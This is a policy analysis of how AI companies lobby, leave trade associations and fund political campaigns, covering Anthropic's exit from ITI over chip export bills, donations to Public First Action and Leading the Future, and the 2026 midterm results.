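OpenAI's federal lobbying filings are a poor check on the blueprint because they list the subjects it lobbied on but rarely the position it took. Its positions on state bills are more useful. Its objection to frequent outside evaluations in Massachusetts fits the blueprint, which gives that work to federal experts. Its support for SB 3444, the Illinois bill limiting developers' liability, fits less well, because the blueprint supports liability for severe harms and opposes a blanket safe harbor. OpenAI could argue that the Illinois protection wasn't a blanket one because it had conditions, but those conditions were easy to meet.

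No leaked OpenAI bill is publicly known that would allow the same comparison as Anthropic's. This makes Anthropic look worse than companies whose private requests have not leaked. The leak shows a gap between Anthropic's public and private positions, but it does not show whether its rivals have smaller gaps.

### What the lobbying totals show

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). That was 26 percent more than in the first quarter and more than twice as much as a year earlier. OpenAI spent $1.2 million, up almost 18 percent from the first quarter. Meta spent $5.99 million, down 15 percent from the first quarter but still nearly twice as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

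These sums are small for companies of this size. A year at Anthropic's rate would cost about $8 million, or 0.1 percent of the $7 billion a year it was earning in October 2025. A company could spend that much whether or not it meant what it said about safety, so the total works poorly as a costly signal.

The totals also mix very different subjects, and they don't show which side a company took. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Meta's larger total covers its social networks as well as AI.

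Some of the most important lobbying hardly appears in the totals. They leave out state capitals, where companies have fought over most of the AI laws passed so far, and they don't measure an executive's influence very well. Amodei describes working on SB 1047 for many hours a day over several weeks, during which he called the governor and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. A call from a chief executive costs almost nothing and may matter more than a month of ordinary lobbying.

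### Inconsistency and ordinary bargaining

A company that asks for less in private than in public may still be sincere. Suppose a company wants a law that rates 8 out of 10 for strictness, and Congress will otherwise pass one that rates 4. If the company asks for 8, legislators have a 20 percent chance of taking it seriously and settling at 6. Otherwise they ignore it and the law stays at 4, so the average result is 4.4. If the company asks for 5, they take it seriously and settle at 4.5. A sincere company should therefore ask for 5, even though it wants 8.

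Amodei defends Anthropic's record in roughly this way, saying it pushes for the strongest law it thinks can pass. The argument depends on the odds that a stronger request would be taken seriously. If asking for 8 had a 30 percent chance of being taken seriously, the average result would be 4.6, and the company should ask for what it wants. Companies are also poor judges of these odds when the weaker law would suit them better.

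Bargaining doesn't explain very well what the draft says about evaluators. A bipartisan bill already required evaluators to be licensed, so Anthropic didn't have to drop licensing to get a hearing. Senators were also negotiating another AI bill, which had run into trouble partly because Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. Bargaining better explains the thresholds that Anthropic copied from an existing law, and the court procedure, since the June framework had asked for safeguards against misuse.

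Anthropic's public and private positions come closest to real inconsistency on preemption. The company had said publicly that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a federal law as strong as Anthropic's own framework, but the text it proposed privately would have overridden them in exchange for something weaker. It has since admitted that the text went too far. Anthropic may have been careless, or its lawyers may have defaulted to language that protects a client. He et al. explain mismatched corporate lobbying as a lack of coordination between parts of a company, which fits a draft that the chief executive never read.

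A legislator doesn't need to settle which of these it was, because a company whose private text departs from its public position is an unreliable guide to what it will support, even if the departure was accidental. Legislators can protect themselves by asking for the text before relying on the position. An open change of position is different because legislators can see it happen, though Altman's reversal on licensing is still a reason not to count on OpenAI's support for an idea lasting two years.

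### Testimony and lobbying by developer

None of the six companies appears to have sent Congress a witness who opposed a trade association's position by name.

- Anthropic: testified for testing, audits and chip export controls, but privately circulated a draft bill that was weaker than its public framework on preemption and evaluators.
- OpenAI: testified for licensing in 2023 and against government approval in 2025, and published a 2026 blueprint that fits the later position.
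- Google: testified on AI and cyberattacks in 2025, with no private AI bill available for comparison.
- Microsoft: testified in 2023 that licensing was necessary in some high-risk cases, with no private AI bill available for comparison.
- Meta: testified in defence of open models in 2023, and spent more on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than Anthropic and OpenAI combined.
- xAI: no testimony found, though Musk attended Schumer's closed meeting, where everyone endorsed a government role.

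## Withholding dues and leaving a trade association

A company that leaves a trade association saves money at first because it stops paying dues. But it loses what the dues bought, including services, access to legislators, a say in the association's positions, and help when the company gets into trouble.

Suppose a company pays $0.5 million a year in dues and gets services and access worth $1.5 million. It also has a 10 percent chance each year of needing the association's help, which would be worth $20 million, or $2 million a year on average. After subtracting the dues it saves, leaving costs the company $3 million a year. In the earlier dollar example, being believed was worth $15 million, so this cost alone wouldn't stop an opportunist from leaving in order to be believed.

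The effect on the bill matters more. Leaving can help a bill by showing legislators that the industry is divided, or hurt it by removing a supporter from the association's meetings. The table shows each company's first-year payoff, again assuming that the bill would be worth $200 million to the sincere company and cost the opportunist $200 million.

| Effect of leaving on the bill's chance of passing | Sincere company | Opportunist |
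|---|---|---|
| Rises by 8 percentage points | +$28m | −$4m |
| No change | +$12m | +$12m |
| Falls by 3 points | +$6m | +$18m |

In the last row, the opportunist gains more from leaving than the sincere company does, because it gets the credit for leaving while the association lobbies harder against a bill the opportunist dislikes. An exit is therefore better evidence of sincerity when the company had little influence within the association and legislators were likely to notice its departure.

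### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation, which he called exit, with complaining in order to change it, which he called voice. An organisation listens more to a member who could leave, but it loses its best critics if the members who care most leave first. Hirschman also pointed out that people who leave may still be affected by what the organisation does. For example, a company that quits its trade association is still subject to the laws the association lobbied for.

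A threat to leave works only if the association would lose more by ignoring it than by giving in. Suppose a member that pays $500,000 threatens to quit unless the association withdraws a letter, and three chipmakers that each pay the same amount would quit if it did. The association would lose $500,000 by keeping the letter and $1.5 million by withdrawing it, so it keeps the letter. Four members threatening to leave together would have a better chance.

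| Act | What the company gives up | Can outsiders see it? | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private threat to leave | Nothing, unless it has to follow through | No | By dropping the threat |
| Withholding dues | Perhaps services, if the association suspends it | Only if someone discloses it | By paying |
| Resigning from the board | Some influence over positions | Usually | By winning a seat again |
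| Leaving | Services, access, influence and help | If someone announces it or the member list changes | By rejoining |

Hirschman described a boycott as a temporary exit by people who promise to return if the organisation changes. Withholding dues works the same way, since the association can recover the money by changing its position. A member that has left for good gives it no such incentive. But the company saves money while it waits, and neither side has much reason to publicise the dispute, so withholding dues is a poor public signal.

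Nike resigned from the board of the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over climate policy but remained a member, saying it could argue for climate legislation better from inside. A board seat makes a company more responsible for an association's positions, so a company that gives up its seat faces less embarrassment over them while keeping the association's services. It may also have less influence on the positions it objects to.

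Leaving is mostly an installment cost, because the company goes without the association's services for every year it stays out. If that costs the company $3 million a year, it would use up $15 million worth of credit for leaving in five years. A company that left only for the credit would have a reason to rejoin quietly before then, so observers should recheck the membership list in later years.

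### Earlier departures

The best-known exits have been over climate policy. The table includes the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and state legislators write model bills together. ALEC isn't strictly a trade association, but companies pay to belong to it and use it to influence laws.

| Who left | What they left | What the organisation did next | Similar groups they stayed in |
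|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and the utilities PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon | US Chamber of Commerce, 2009 | Kept fighting federal limits on greenhouse gases | The utilities stayed in the Edison Electric Institute |
| Google and Microsoft | ALEC, 2014 | Denied that it rejected climate science, and kept opposing renewable energy mandates | Both stayed in the California Chamber of Commerce |
| Shell | American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), announced in 2019 | Little sign of change by 2023 | American Petroleum Institute (API) |
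| BP | AFPM and two western US oil associations, announced in 2020 | Little sign of change at AFPM by 2023 | API |
| Total | API, 2021 | Endorsed a price on carbon two months later | International Association of Oil & Gas Producers |

None of these exits clearly caused an association to change its position. The strongest case is API's endorsement of a carbon price, but President Biden had taken office that January and oil companies were expecting new climate rules anyway. The exits from AFPM more clearly failed to change its position. Planet Tracker's *Guilty by Association?* reports that the chemical company LyondellBasell still classed AFPM as misaligned with the Paris Agreement in 2023. LyondellBasell remained a member and promised to keep evaluating its membership.

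The companies probably didn't lose much either. The utilities already had an association that specialised in electricity, and other associations, including ITI, still represent Apple (Freifeld, 2026, *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'*). Shell was selling or closing several of its US refineries around the time it left AFPM, the refiners' lobby, so AFPM's services were becoming less useful to it.

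Some of the companies also had commercial reasons to want climate rules. Exelon owned the largest group of nuclear plants in the United States, which would earn more if coal and gas plants had to pay for their emissions. Its exit was good evidence that it wanted limits on carbon, but not that it was worried about the climate. Apple had less to gain from the limits, but its customers might have thought better of it for leaving.

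The exits from ALEC show how dues paid for one purpose can fund another. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had funded ALEC because of an unrelated issue and called that a mistake. Facebook (now Meta) said it had tried to change ALEC from inside and was unlikely to renew its membership. Outsiders couldn't check how hard Facebook had tried, but its willingness to leave made the claim somewhat more believable.

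Companies can also oppose an association's position while remaining members. In 2023 the California Chamber of Commerce fought a bill requiring large companies to disclose their carbon emissions. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, all members, publicly backed the bill, and it became law. Meager reports that Deborah McNamara of ClimateVoice, a group that encourages employees to push their companies on climate policy, thinks the bill could have failed without big companies' support. If she is right, those three companies achieved more by speaking up as members than other companies did by leaving the US Chamber, though California's legislature was much friendlier to climate regulation than Congress was.

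Companies that leave a trade association can start a new group to regain some of the influence they lose. Danone, Mars, Nestlé and Unilever formed the Sustainable Food Policy Alliance after leaving the Grocery Manufacturers Association over policy. The alliance supported federal emissions standards for power plants in 2023, but in 2021 it had argued against a regulated carbon market in comments to the Department of Agriculture.

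### Why most companies stay

Meager reports that at least 37 companies have said in public filings that their trade associations don't share their climate positions, yet remain members. A 2022 study by the nonprofit Ceres, which Planet Tracker cites, found that only 8 percent of 104 large US companies had publicly assessed their associations' climate positions. Five percent acknowledged that those associations obstructed climate policy, and 3 percent said they had acted on it.

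Meager interviewed former chief sustainability officers from three large technology companies in California. All three had regularly felt that their trade associations, especially the Chamber of Commerce, misrepresented their companies' views on climate policy. One said the Chamber's climate lobbying wasn't bad enough to outweigh its usefulness on cybersecurity, data privacy and tax. The officer called this "heartbreaking" for someone who cared about the climate.

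Under this explanation, staying is weak evidence of what a company wants on any one issue. If membership is worth $3 million a year to a company after dues, and the association's climate lobbying does $1 million of damage to its interests, the company will stay even if it sincerely objects to that lobbying. But a legislator can still usefully infer that the company cares less about its objection than about the association's tax and privacy lobbying.

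Another officer told Meager that leaving brings some short-term benefit, but asked "how long is a news cycle?" and argued that lasting change has to come from within. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, called the companies' reasons for staying a "cop-out", because associations need their members' fees and members can tell them to stop obstructing climate policy.

Planet Tracker is also sceptical that members can change an association from within. Some members of the US Chamber have been trying since 2017, and Planet Tracker judges that they have failed. Bayer discussed carbon capture many times with VCI, the German chemical industry association, including in VCI's highest climate committee. VCI kept its position, so Bayer publicly distanced itself on that issue but stayed a member.

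Planet Tracker recommends that companies set a deadline for changing an association, since without one they can keep saying they are working on it. A company that publicly promised to leave by a certain date unless its association dropped a position would be tying its hands, and the promise would be easy to check. Bayer says only that its process for dealing with disagreements could end in its leaving, which doesn't commit it to anything.

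### Anthropic's departure from ITI

On September 3, 2026, ITI asked the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to remove three chip export bills from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three and left ITI over its efforts to block them, Curi (2026) reported on September 8 in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and allow time for a review before it could license exports of sensitive chips to adversaries. Legislators had shortened the review period from two years to 18 months, which ITI still called "an eternity".
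- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

ITI confirmed why Anthropic had left but still opposed the bills, arguing that they would weaken American companies in world markets. It said its members were "aligned" against the bills, which was easier to say after Anthropic's departure. The remaining members included Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, and the bills would restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

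The disagreement dated back to at least September 2025, when ITI (2025) warned congressional leaders in a letter that the Chip Security Act would let Chinese chipmakers advertise their products as "tracking-free". In June 2026, Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee on ITI's behalf that mandatory tracking would make foreign customers more afraid of US government control. Flynn also cited an Anthropic cybersecurity programme as an example of ITI members' work, so Anthropic was presumably a member by then.

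Anthropic seems to have stayed for nearly three months after ITI criticised one of the bills in front of a Senate committee. It may have used the time to argue inside ITI, or it may have been willing to tolerate criticism of one bill but not a campaign against all three. It may also have been waiting until leaving would get the most attention, since the Senate was due back from its summer break on September 14 with the defence bill still to debate. Anthropic could have wanted the bills to pass under any of these explanations.

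The two sides agreed on some points. Flynn supported a $215 million budget increase for the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, and wanted the United States and its allies to control chipmaking equipment together. They disagreed partly about whether Congress should write the restrictions into law or leave them to the department.

ITI's "consensus" also doesn't show how strongly each member objected, or to what. Nvidia also belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which described the tracking rules in March 2026 as "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and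 Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Nvidia could also think tracking was feasible and still not want it. But if Foster's account is right, the association made a technical objection that Nvidia's own representatives didn't share.

### Whether the exit could have changed the outcome

The bills had strong support in Congress before Anthropic left. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative group that backed them. By July the Senate's defence bill was due to include all three, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office.

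The restrictions could still have failed, because Semafor reported that the White House opposed them, and the House and Senate had to agree on a final defence bill. Anthropic's exit gave supporters an example of a leading AI developer that wanted the restrictions badly enough to leave its trade association. But legislators learned little new about Anthropic's position from the exit, because Chhabra (2025) had testified for the company in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in China's ability to catch up in AI.

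Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first backed the bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the final defense bill. Scott had many other reasons to support them, and there is no good evidence that Anthropic's exit influenced him. The near-unanimous committee votes came months before Anthropic left, so its exit can't have caused them.

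Anthropic probably lost little influence by leaving. If ITI's 80 members had put in equal effort, and Anthropic had wanted a position of 10 on the earlier scale while the other 79 wanted 2, Anthropic's exit would have moved ITI's position from 2.1 to 2.0. Companies with more money at stake probably put in more effort than Anthropic did, so the real loss may have been even smaller.

### What membership was worth in March 2026

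Anthropic had needed the industry's help six months before it left. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out its products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Pentagon's suppliers to remove them too. On March 4, ITI wrote to Hegseth that the government could lose access to the best American technology if it labelled a company a supply-chain risk over a procurement dispute. Freifeld called the letter the first significant support Anthropic had received from the technology industry.

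Four other associations wrote to Trump the same day: TechNet, CCIA, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Business Software Alliance. In their letter, TechNet's *Advancing American AI Innovation* (2026), they asked the administration to reconsider the designation and settle the dispute through normal procurement procedures. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) notes that the groups represent companies including Google and Apple, so Google was helping to pay for the defence of one of its main competitors.

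ITI, TechNet, CCIA and SIIA also filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit on March 16 (TechNet, 2026) and another in a federal appeals court in April. In the second, they argued that the designation had turned a disagreement about contract terms into a threat to the whole industry's dealings with the government.

This support could have helped Anthropic a great deal, since the designation threatened its sales to every company that supplies the military. However, the associations may have acted for their other members' sake. They told Trump that they were worried about the precedent "rather than the treatment of any one company", and neither their letter nor ITI's mentioned Anthropic. It isn't clear whether Anthropic even belonged to CCIA, SIIA or the Business Software Alliance.

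If so, leaving costs less than it appears to. In the opening example, the association's help was worth $2 million a year. If a non-member would still receive three-quarters of that help, leaving means losing only $0.5 million of it, and the total cost of leaving falls from $3 million a year to $1.5 million.

Anthropic still took some risk by leaving. ITI had just spoken up for Anthropic against a hostile administration, and it may be less eager to do so again for a company that quit over the group's lobbying. Freifeld also points out that the technology industry includes Anthropic's investors, suppliers and customers. Nvidia is the most awkward of these, because Anthropic needs large numbers of chips and was supporting bills that would cut Nvidia's sales. That support had already annoyed Nvidia, so leaving ITI probably did little further harm to the relationship.

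### Why Anthropic left over chips

The exit is good evidence that Anthropic wanted the three bills, but the bills wouldn't restrict Anthropic very much. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and the bills would make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with it. They might also make chips easier for American companies to buy, if Nvidia had to sell fewer to China. A company that cared only about its market share could have supported the same bills and left ITI for the same reason.

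OpenAI stayed in ITI, which is weak evidence that commercial advantage doesn't fully explain why Anthropic left. OpenAI also competes with Chinese developers and would also benefit if they had fewer chips, so the same motive should have pushed it towards leaving. Anthropic may have been more worried about national security, or it may have expected more credit for acting on that worry. OpenAI may also have valued ITI's other services more, so staying doesn't show that it opposed the bills.

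Anthropic's restrictions on its own customers are better evidence of a security motive. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities from China and other restricted regions. Chhabra said no other frontier developer had done this. Unlike the chip bills, this policy cost Anthropic sales. It also helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese competitors to train their models on Claude's answers, a practice Flynn described to the Senate as a way of stealing American developers' work.

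The exit is much weaker evidence of Anthropic's position on AI safety law. According to Shaw, while Anthropic was a member, ITI lobbied for a federal framework that would override state AI laws, limit developers' liability and make safety standards voluntary. States had passed more than 100 AI bills in 2025. Shaw's article appeared on June 10, 2026, the day Anthropic published its own proposal for mandatory testing. Anthropic also opposed the liability protection in the Illinois bill SB 3444, but it didn't leave ITI over any of these issues.

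Anthropic may have cared more about chips, or found it easier to take a stand on an issue where the law would burden other companies. It may also have thought it could still influence ITI on safety law, where the two were closer than their starting positions suggest. ITI praised a draft federal bill in June that included mandatory audits, and Anthropic was willing to accept some preemption in return for federal rules. On chips, ITI wanted all three bills removed and Anthropic wanted all three passed, so there was less room for compromise.

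If Anthropic is still a member of TechNet, leaving over the group's lobbying would be stronger evidence that it values safety regulation than leaving ITI would be. TechNet lobbied against SB 53 as written and objected to the audits in Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic supported both bills and would have to comply with them, so it would be giving up an ally for the sake of rules that bind it, whereas the rules at issue with ITI mainly bind chipmakers.

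### Exits and memberships by developer

Memberships and departures are easier to trace than withheld dues, which neither a company nor its association has much reason to disclose.

- Anthropic: left ITI in September 2026 over three chip export bills.
- OpenAI: was still a member of ITI when Anthropic left.
- Google: was still a member of ITI when Anthropic left, but had quit ALEC in 2014 and later broken publicly with the California Chamber of Commerce over climate disclosure.
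- Microsoft: left ALEC in 2014 and opposed the California Chamber's position on the same climate bill, and listed ITI among its memberships in fiscal 2024.
- Meta: said in 2014, as Facebook, that it was unlikely to renew its ALEC membership, and listed ITI among its memberships in 2025.
- xAI: its memberships are unknown, so outsiders probably wouldn't notice if it left an association.

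## Paying for campaigns against the industry's position

A company that pays for a political campaign loses the money whether or not the campaign succeeds, and outsiders often know the exact amount. This makes a donation the clearest sunk cost a dissenting company can offer. By comparison, a company that leaves a trade association loses help it might never have needed, and the harm it suffers from breaking a promise depends on who notices.

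A gift separates sincere companies from opportunists only if it helps a cause that the opportunists dislike. A gift of the same size to a children's hospital would show that a company was rich, but not what it thought about regulation.

A donation can still be weaker evidence than it looks. The sum may be tiny compared with the company's revenue, or the donor may forbid the uses that would matter most. The money may also be an executive's own, so that the company gives up nothing.

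Some donations are also hard to trace. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. But a 501(c)(4) nonprofit can campaign on issues and pass money to super PACs without disclosing where it came from, so a company could announce a gift to one side and secretly give more to the other.

### Proposition 23

In 2010, California voted on Proposition 23, which would have suspended the state's climate law until unemployment, then about 12 percent, stayed at or below 5.5 percent for a year. Two Texas oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, provided most of the money for the measure. Pacific Gas & Electric, a utility that had left the US Chamber of Commerce over climate policy a year earlier, gave $500,000 to the campaign against it. Voters rejected the measure by a wide margin.

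PG&E's gift was public, came from the company and helped to defeat other energy companies, but it was only about 0.004 percent of PG&E's revenue. In the same year, PG&E spent about $46 million, roughly 90 times as much, on Proposition 16, which would have made it harder for local governments to set up rival public utilities. The gift is reasonable evidence that PG&E wanted to keep the climate law, but the comparison suggests that it didn't want this very much.

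Much of the other money against Proposition 23 came from individuals. Tom Steyer, who ran a hedge fund, gave about $5 million of his own, ten times as much as PG&E.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

On February 12, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4) led by Republican and Democratic strategists. The group wants transparency rules for AI developers and export controls on chips, and it opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million.

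With the first gift, Anthropic dissented from a trade association as well as from most of the industry. ITI was lobbying for a federal law that would override state AI rules, and Anthropic was apparently still a member, so it was paying for both sides of the argument, though not equally. The February gift alone was at least 40 times what Microsoft paid ITI in its 2024 fiscal year, and Anthropic's dues are unlikely to have been much higher than Microsoft's.

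In July, Anthropic said that both donations were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action couldn't use them to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic hadn't mentioned this condition in its February announcement, which Bloomberg Government covered that day under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic may have set the condition in February without publicising it, or added it later. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the agreement.

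The condition probably made little difference by the summer, because Public First Action had plenty of other money. The group said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of this came from Anthropic. By July, the group's three affiliated super PACs had spent $20.8 million to support or oppose candidates, according to the Citation Needed tracker of political spending. The $60 million from other donors was almost three times that amount. If Anthropic paid for the group's educational work, the group could spend more of the other money on elections.

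The condition may have mattered more in February, when the group was new. Anthropic may also have needed it for legal reasons, since companies with federal contracts can't give to super PACs and Anthropic had a Pentagon contract at the time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced no such restriction and personally gave $1 million to Public First, the network's main super PAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Public First passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its affiliate that supports Democrats, so some of Amodei's money almost certainly paid for election advertising.

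### Leading the Future and OpenAI

Leading the Future, the super PAC on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million it had raised by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses FEC filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

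Leading the Future said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never arrived. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, quotes a June message to OpenAI's staff in which Brockman said he felt "terrible" that the group had become such a distraction for them and that he had no plans to give more. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes the reversal to pressure from staff. Observers should count the $25 million the Brockmans gave, not the $50 million that Leading the Future announced.

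OpenAI published its statement on political advocacy ten days before Brockman's message. It said it had given nothing to super PACs, had no employee-funded PAC, and had never donated to a candidate or campaign. It also said it does not direct Leading the Future and has no view into how the group operates.

OpenAI had more to do with creating Leading the Future than the statement discloses. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who advised on setting it up. People in AI policy also believe that Lehane chose one of its two leaders, which neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied when asked. None of this means that OpenAI controls the group.

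The statement also doesn't say whether OpenAI has given to nonprofits. Leading the Future's affiliated 501(c)(4), Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors. There is no evidence that OpenAI has given it anything, and OpenAI could settle the question by saying whether it has. The ban on donations from federal contractors may also have limited what OpenAI could give to super PACs. If so, the fact that it didn't give to them is weaker evidence of neutrality.

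### Meta's committees

Meta has set up its own political committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists Forge the Future, which was active in Texas state races, and Making Our Tomorrow, which was active in Illinois. It also lists two dormant committees, one for California and another called American Tech Excellence, with $45 million.

Meta's committees support the industry's side, so they aren't dissent. They are much easier to attribute than Brockman's gift, because Meta is spending its own money and hasn't disowned the result. A legislator can reasonably treat them as evidence of what Meta wants.

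The $45 million may be useful to Meta even if nobody spends it. Gordon and Hafer argued that political spending in general can benefit a company by showing that it is able to fight. A state legislator who knows about the money may drop a bill before Meta has to buy any advertisements. But money in a company's own committee is less of a sunk cost than a gift to an independent group, because the company still has a say in how it is used.

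### The Bores race

The most expensive fight between the two networks was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Micah Lasher defeated Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent about $8.2 million opposing Bores, and Public First's network spent at least $13 million supporting him.

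Most of that money came late. By June 4, Transformer had counted $4.2 million from Think Big and $3 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC. Over the next three weeks, Think Big roughly doubled its spending and Public First's network more than quadrupled its own.

Published totals for the race vary because they count different groups. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First's side. In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) puts that side at about $15 million. The lower figure fits the funding better, since Jobs and Democracy PAC received about $13.3 million from its affiliates that quarter. AIChief gives a combined $19.4 million for all the super PACs that supported Bores, including some outside Public First's network.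 Adding Think Big's spending to that figure brings the total for the race to more than $27 million.

About $10 million of the $13.3 million behind the year's largest pro-safety campaign came from Public First Action, which doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can trace only about a quarter of the money to the people who gave it. If Public First Action followed Anthropic's terms, none of the $10 million came from the company.

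The race also shows little about what anyone wanted from Congress, because Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC told The New Republic (*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*) that the PAC's opponents wanted to end Bores's career in retaliation for the law. This plausibly explains why Leading the Future would spend $8 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another. An observer quoted in Fortune (2026) similarly says that super PACs' strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

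If that was the aim, Leading the Future got little else for its money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The AI money may not have decided the race either, since Fortune reports that Lasher was already expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York.

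### Why the national totals differ

Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, but its FEC report for that period listed receipts of $50.3 million. The larger figure includes affiliated super PACs and nonprofits, and outsiders cannot check the nonprofits' share. By April 2026 the group was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

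FEC figures show that the committee raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. That brings its total to about $75.3 million, close to the $75.5 million in Transformer's tracker.

Transfers between committees also make fundraising and spending totals harder to interpret. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to Think Big and its Republican counterpart, American Mission, in the second quarter of 2026. Anyone who adds up what the three committees received will count that $20 million twice. Transfers also count as spending in FEC reports. By that measure, Leading the Future's main committee had spent $24.4 million by the end of March without directly buying any advertisements for or against a candidate.

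The best measure of election activity is independent expenditures, which pay for messages supporting or opposing a candidate without the candidate's involvement. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million in independent expenditures by AI super PACs as of November 3.

| Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $140 million | Leading the Future's own claim for money raised by April 2026, including nonprofits |
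| $75.5 million | Money that its main committee reported raising by the end of March 2026 |
| $28.4 million | Its network's spending by mid-October, according to Hashim and Irwin |
| $79 million | Independent expenditures by all AI super PACs, on both sides, by November 3 |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

Of the $79 million, $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. These totals don't measure support for regulation, because Leading the Future and Public First each give to both parties.

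### The November results

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that the super PACs on the industry's side struggled to turn their money into victories. Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where Republican Darline Graham lost the Senate race to Annie Andrews.

Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Late filings may explain the difference. One of the super PACs, Building the Future, was new and had spent $2.5 million on Graham by Transformer's December count.

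Public First's network had mixed results. It spent $600,000 opposing Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost to a Democrat. Another group favouring AI regulation had also helped the Democrat. The network spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election.

Most Republicans supported by either network lost, so the results reflect a good year for Democrats more than the influence of AI money. The networks also avoided most of the races that could have tested their influence. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

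Spending on a safe candidate is weak evidence of what a donor wants. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The group wants light regulation and seems unlikely to want that bill, so it presumably wanted access to Moran or a win for its record.

### Applying the checklist

| Gift | Who paid | Amount | Share of company revenue |
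|---|---|---|---|
| To Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million | About 0.6 percent |
| To Public First | Dario Amodei | $1 million | None |
| To Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | None |
| To American Tech Excellence | Meta | $45 million | About 0.03 percent |

Anthropic's share is based on its revenue in October 2025, when it was bringing in $7 billion a year. Its revenue has probably grown since, so the true share is likely smaller. Meta's share is based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion.

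Anthropic's $40 million in gifts is about five times its annual federal lobbying spending at the recent rate, but only about two days' revenue. A company that cared only about its reputation could recover the money if being known for safety raised its sales by 0.6 percent for one year, or slightly more after the cost of serving those customers. That is plausible, since many businesses choose Claude partly because they trust Anthropic. The size of the gifts therefore doesn't rule out opportunism.

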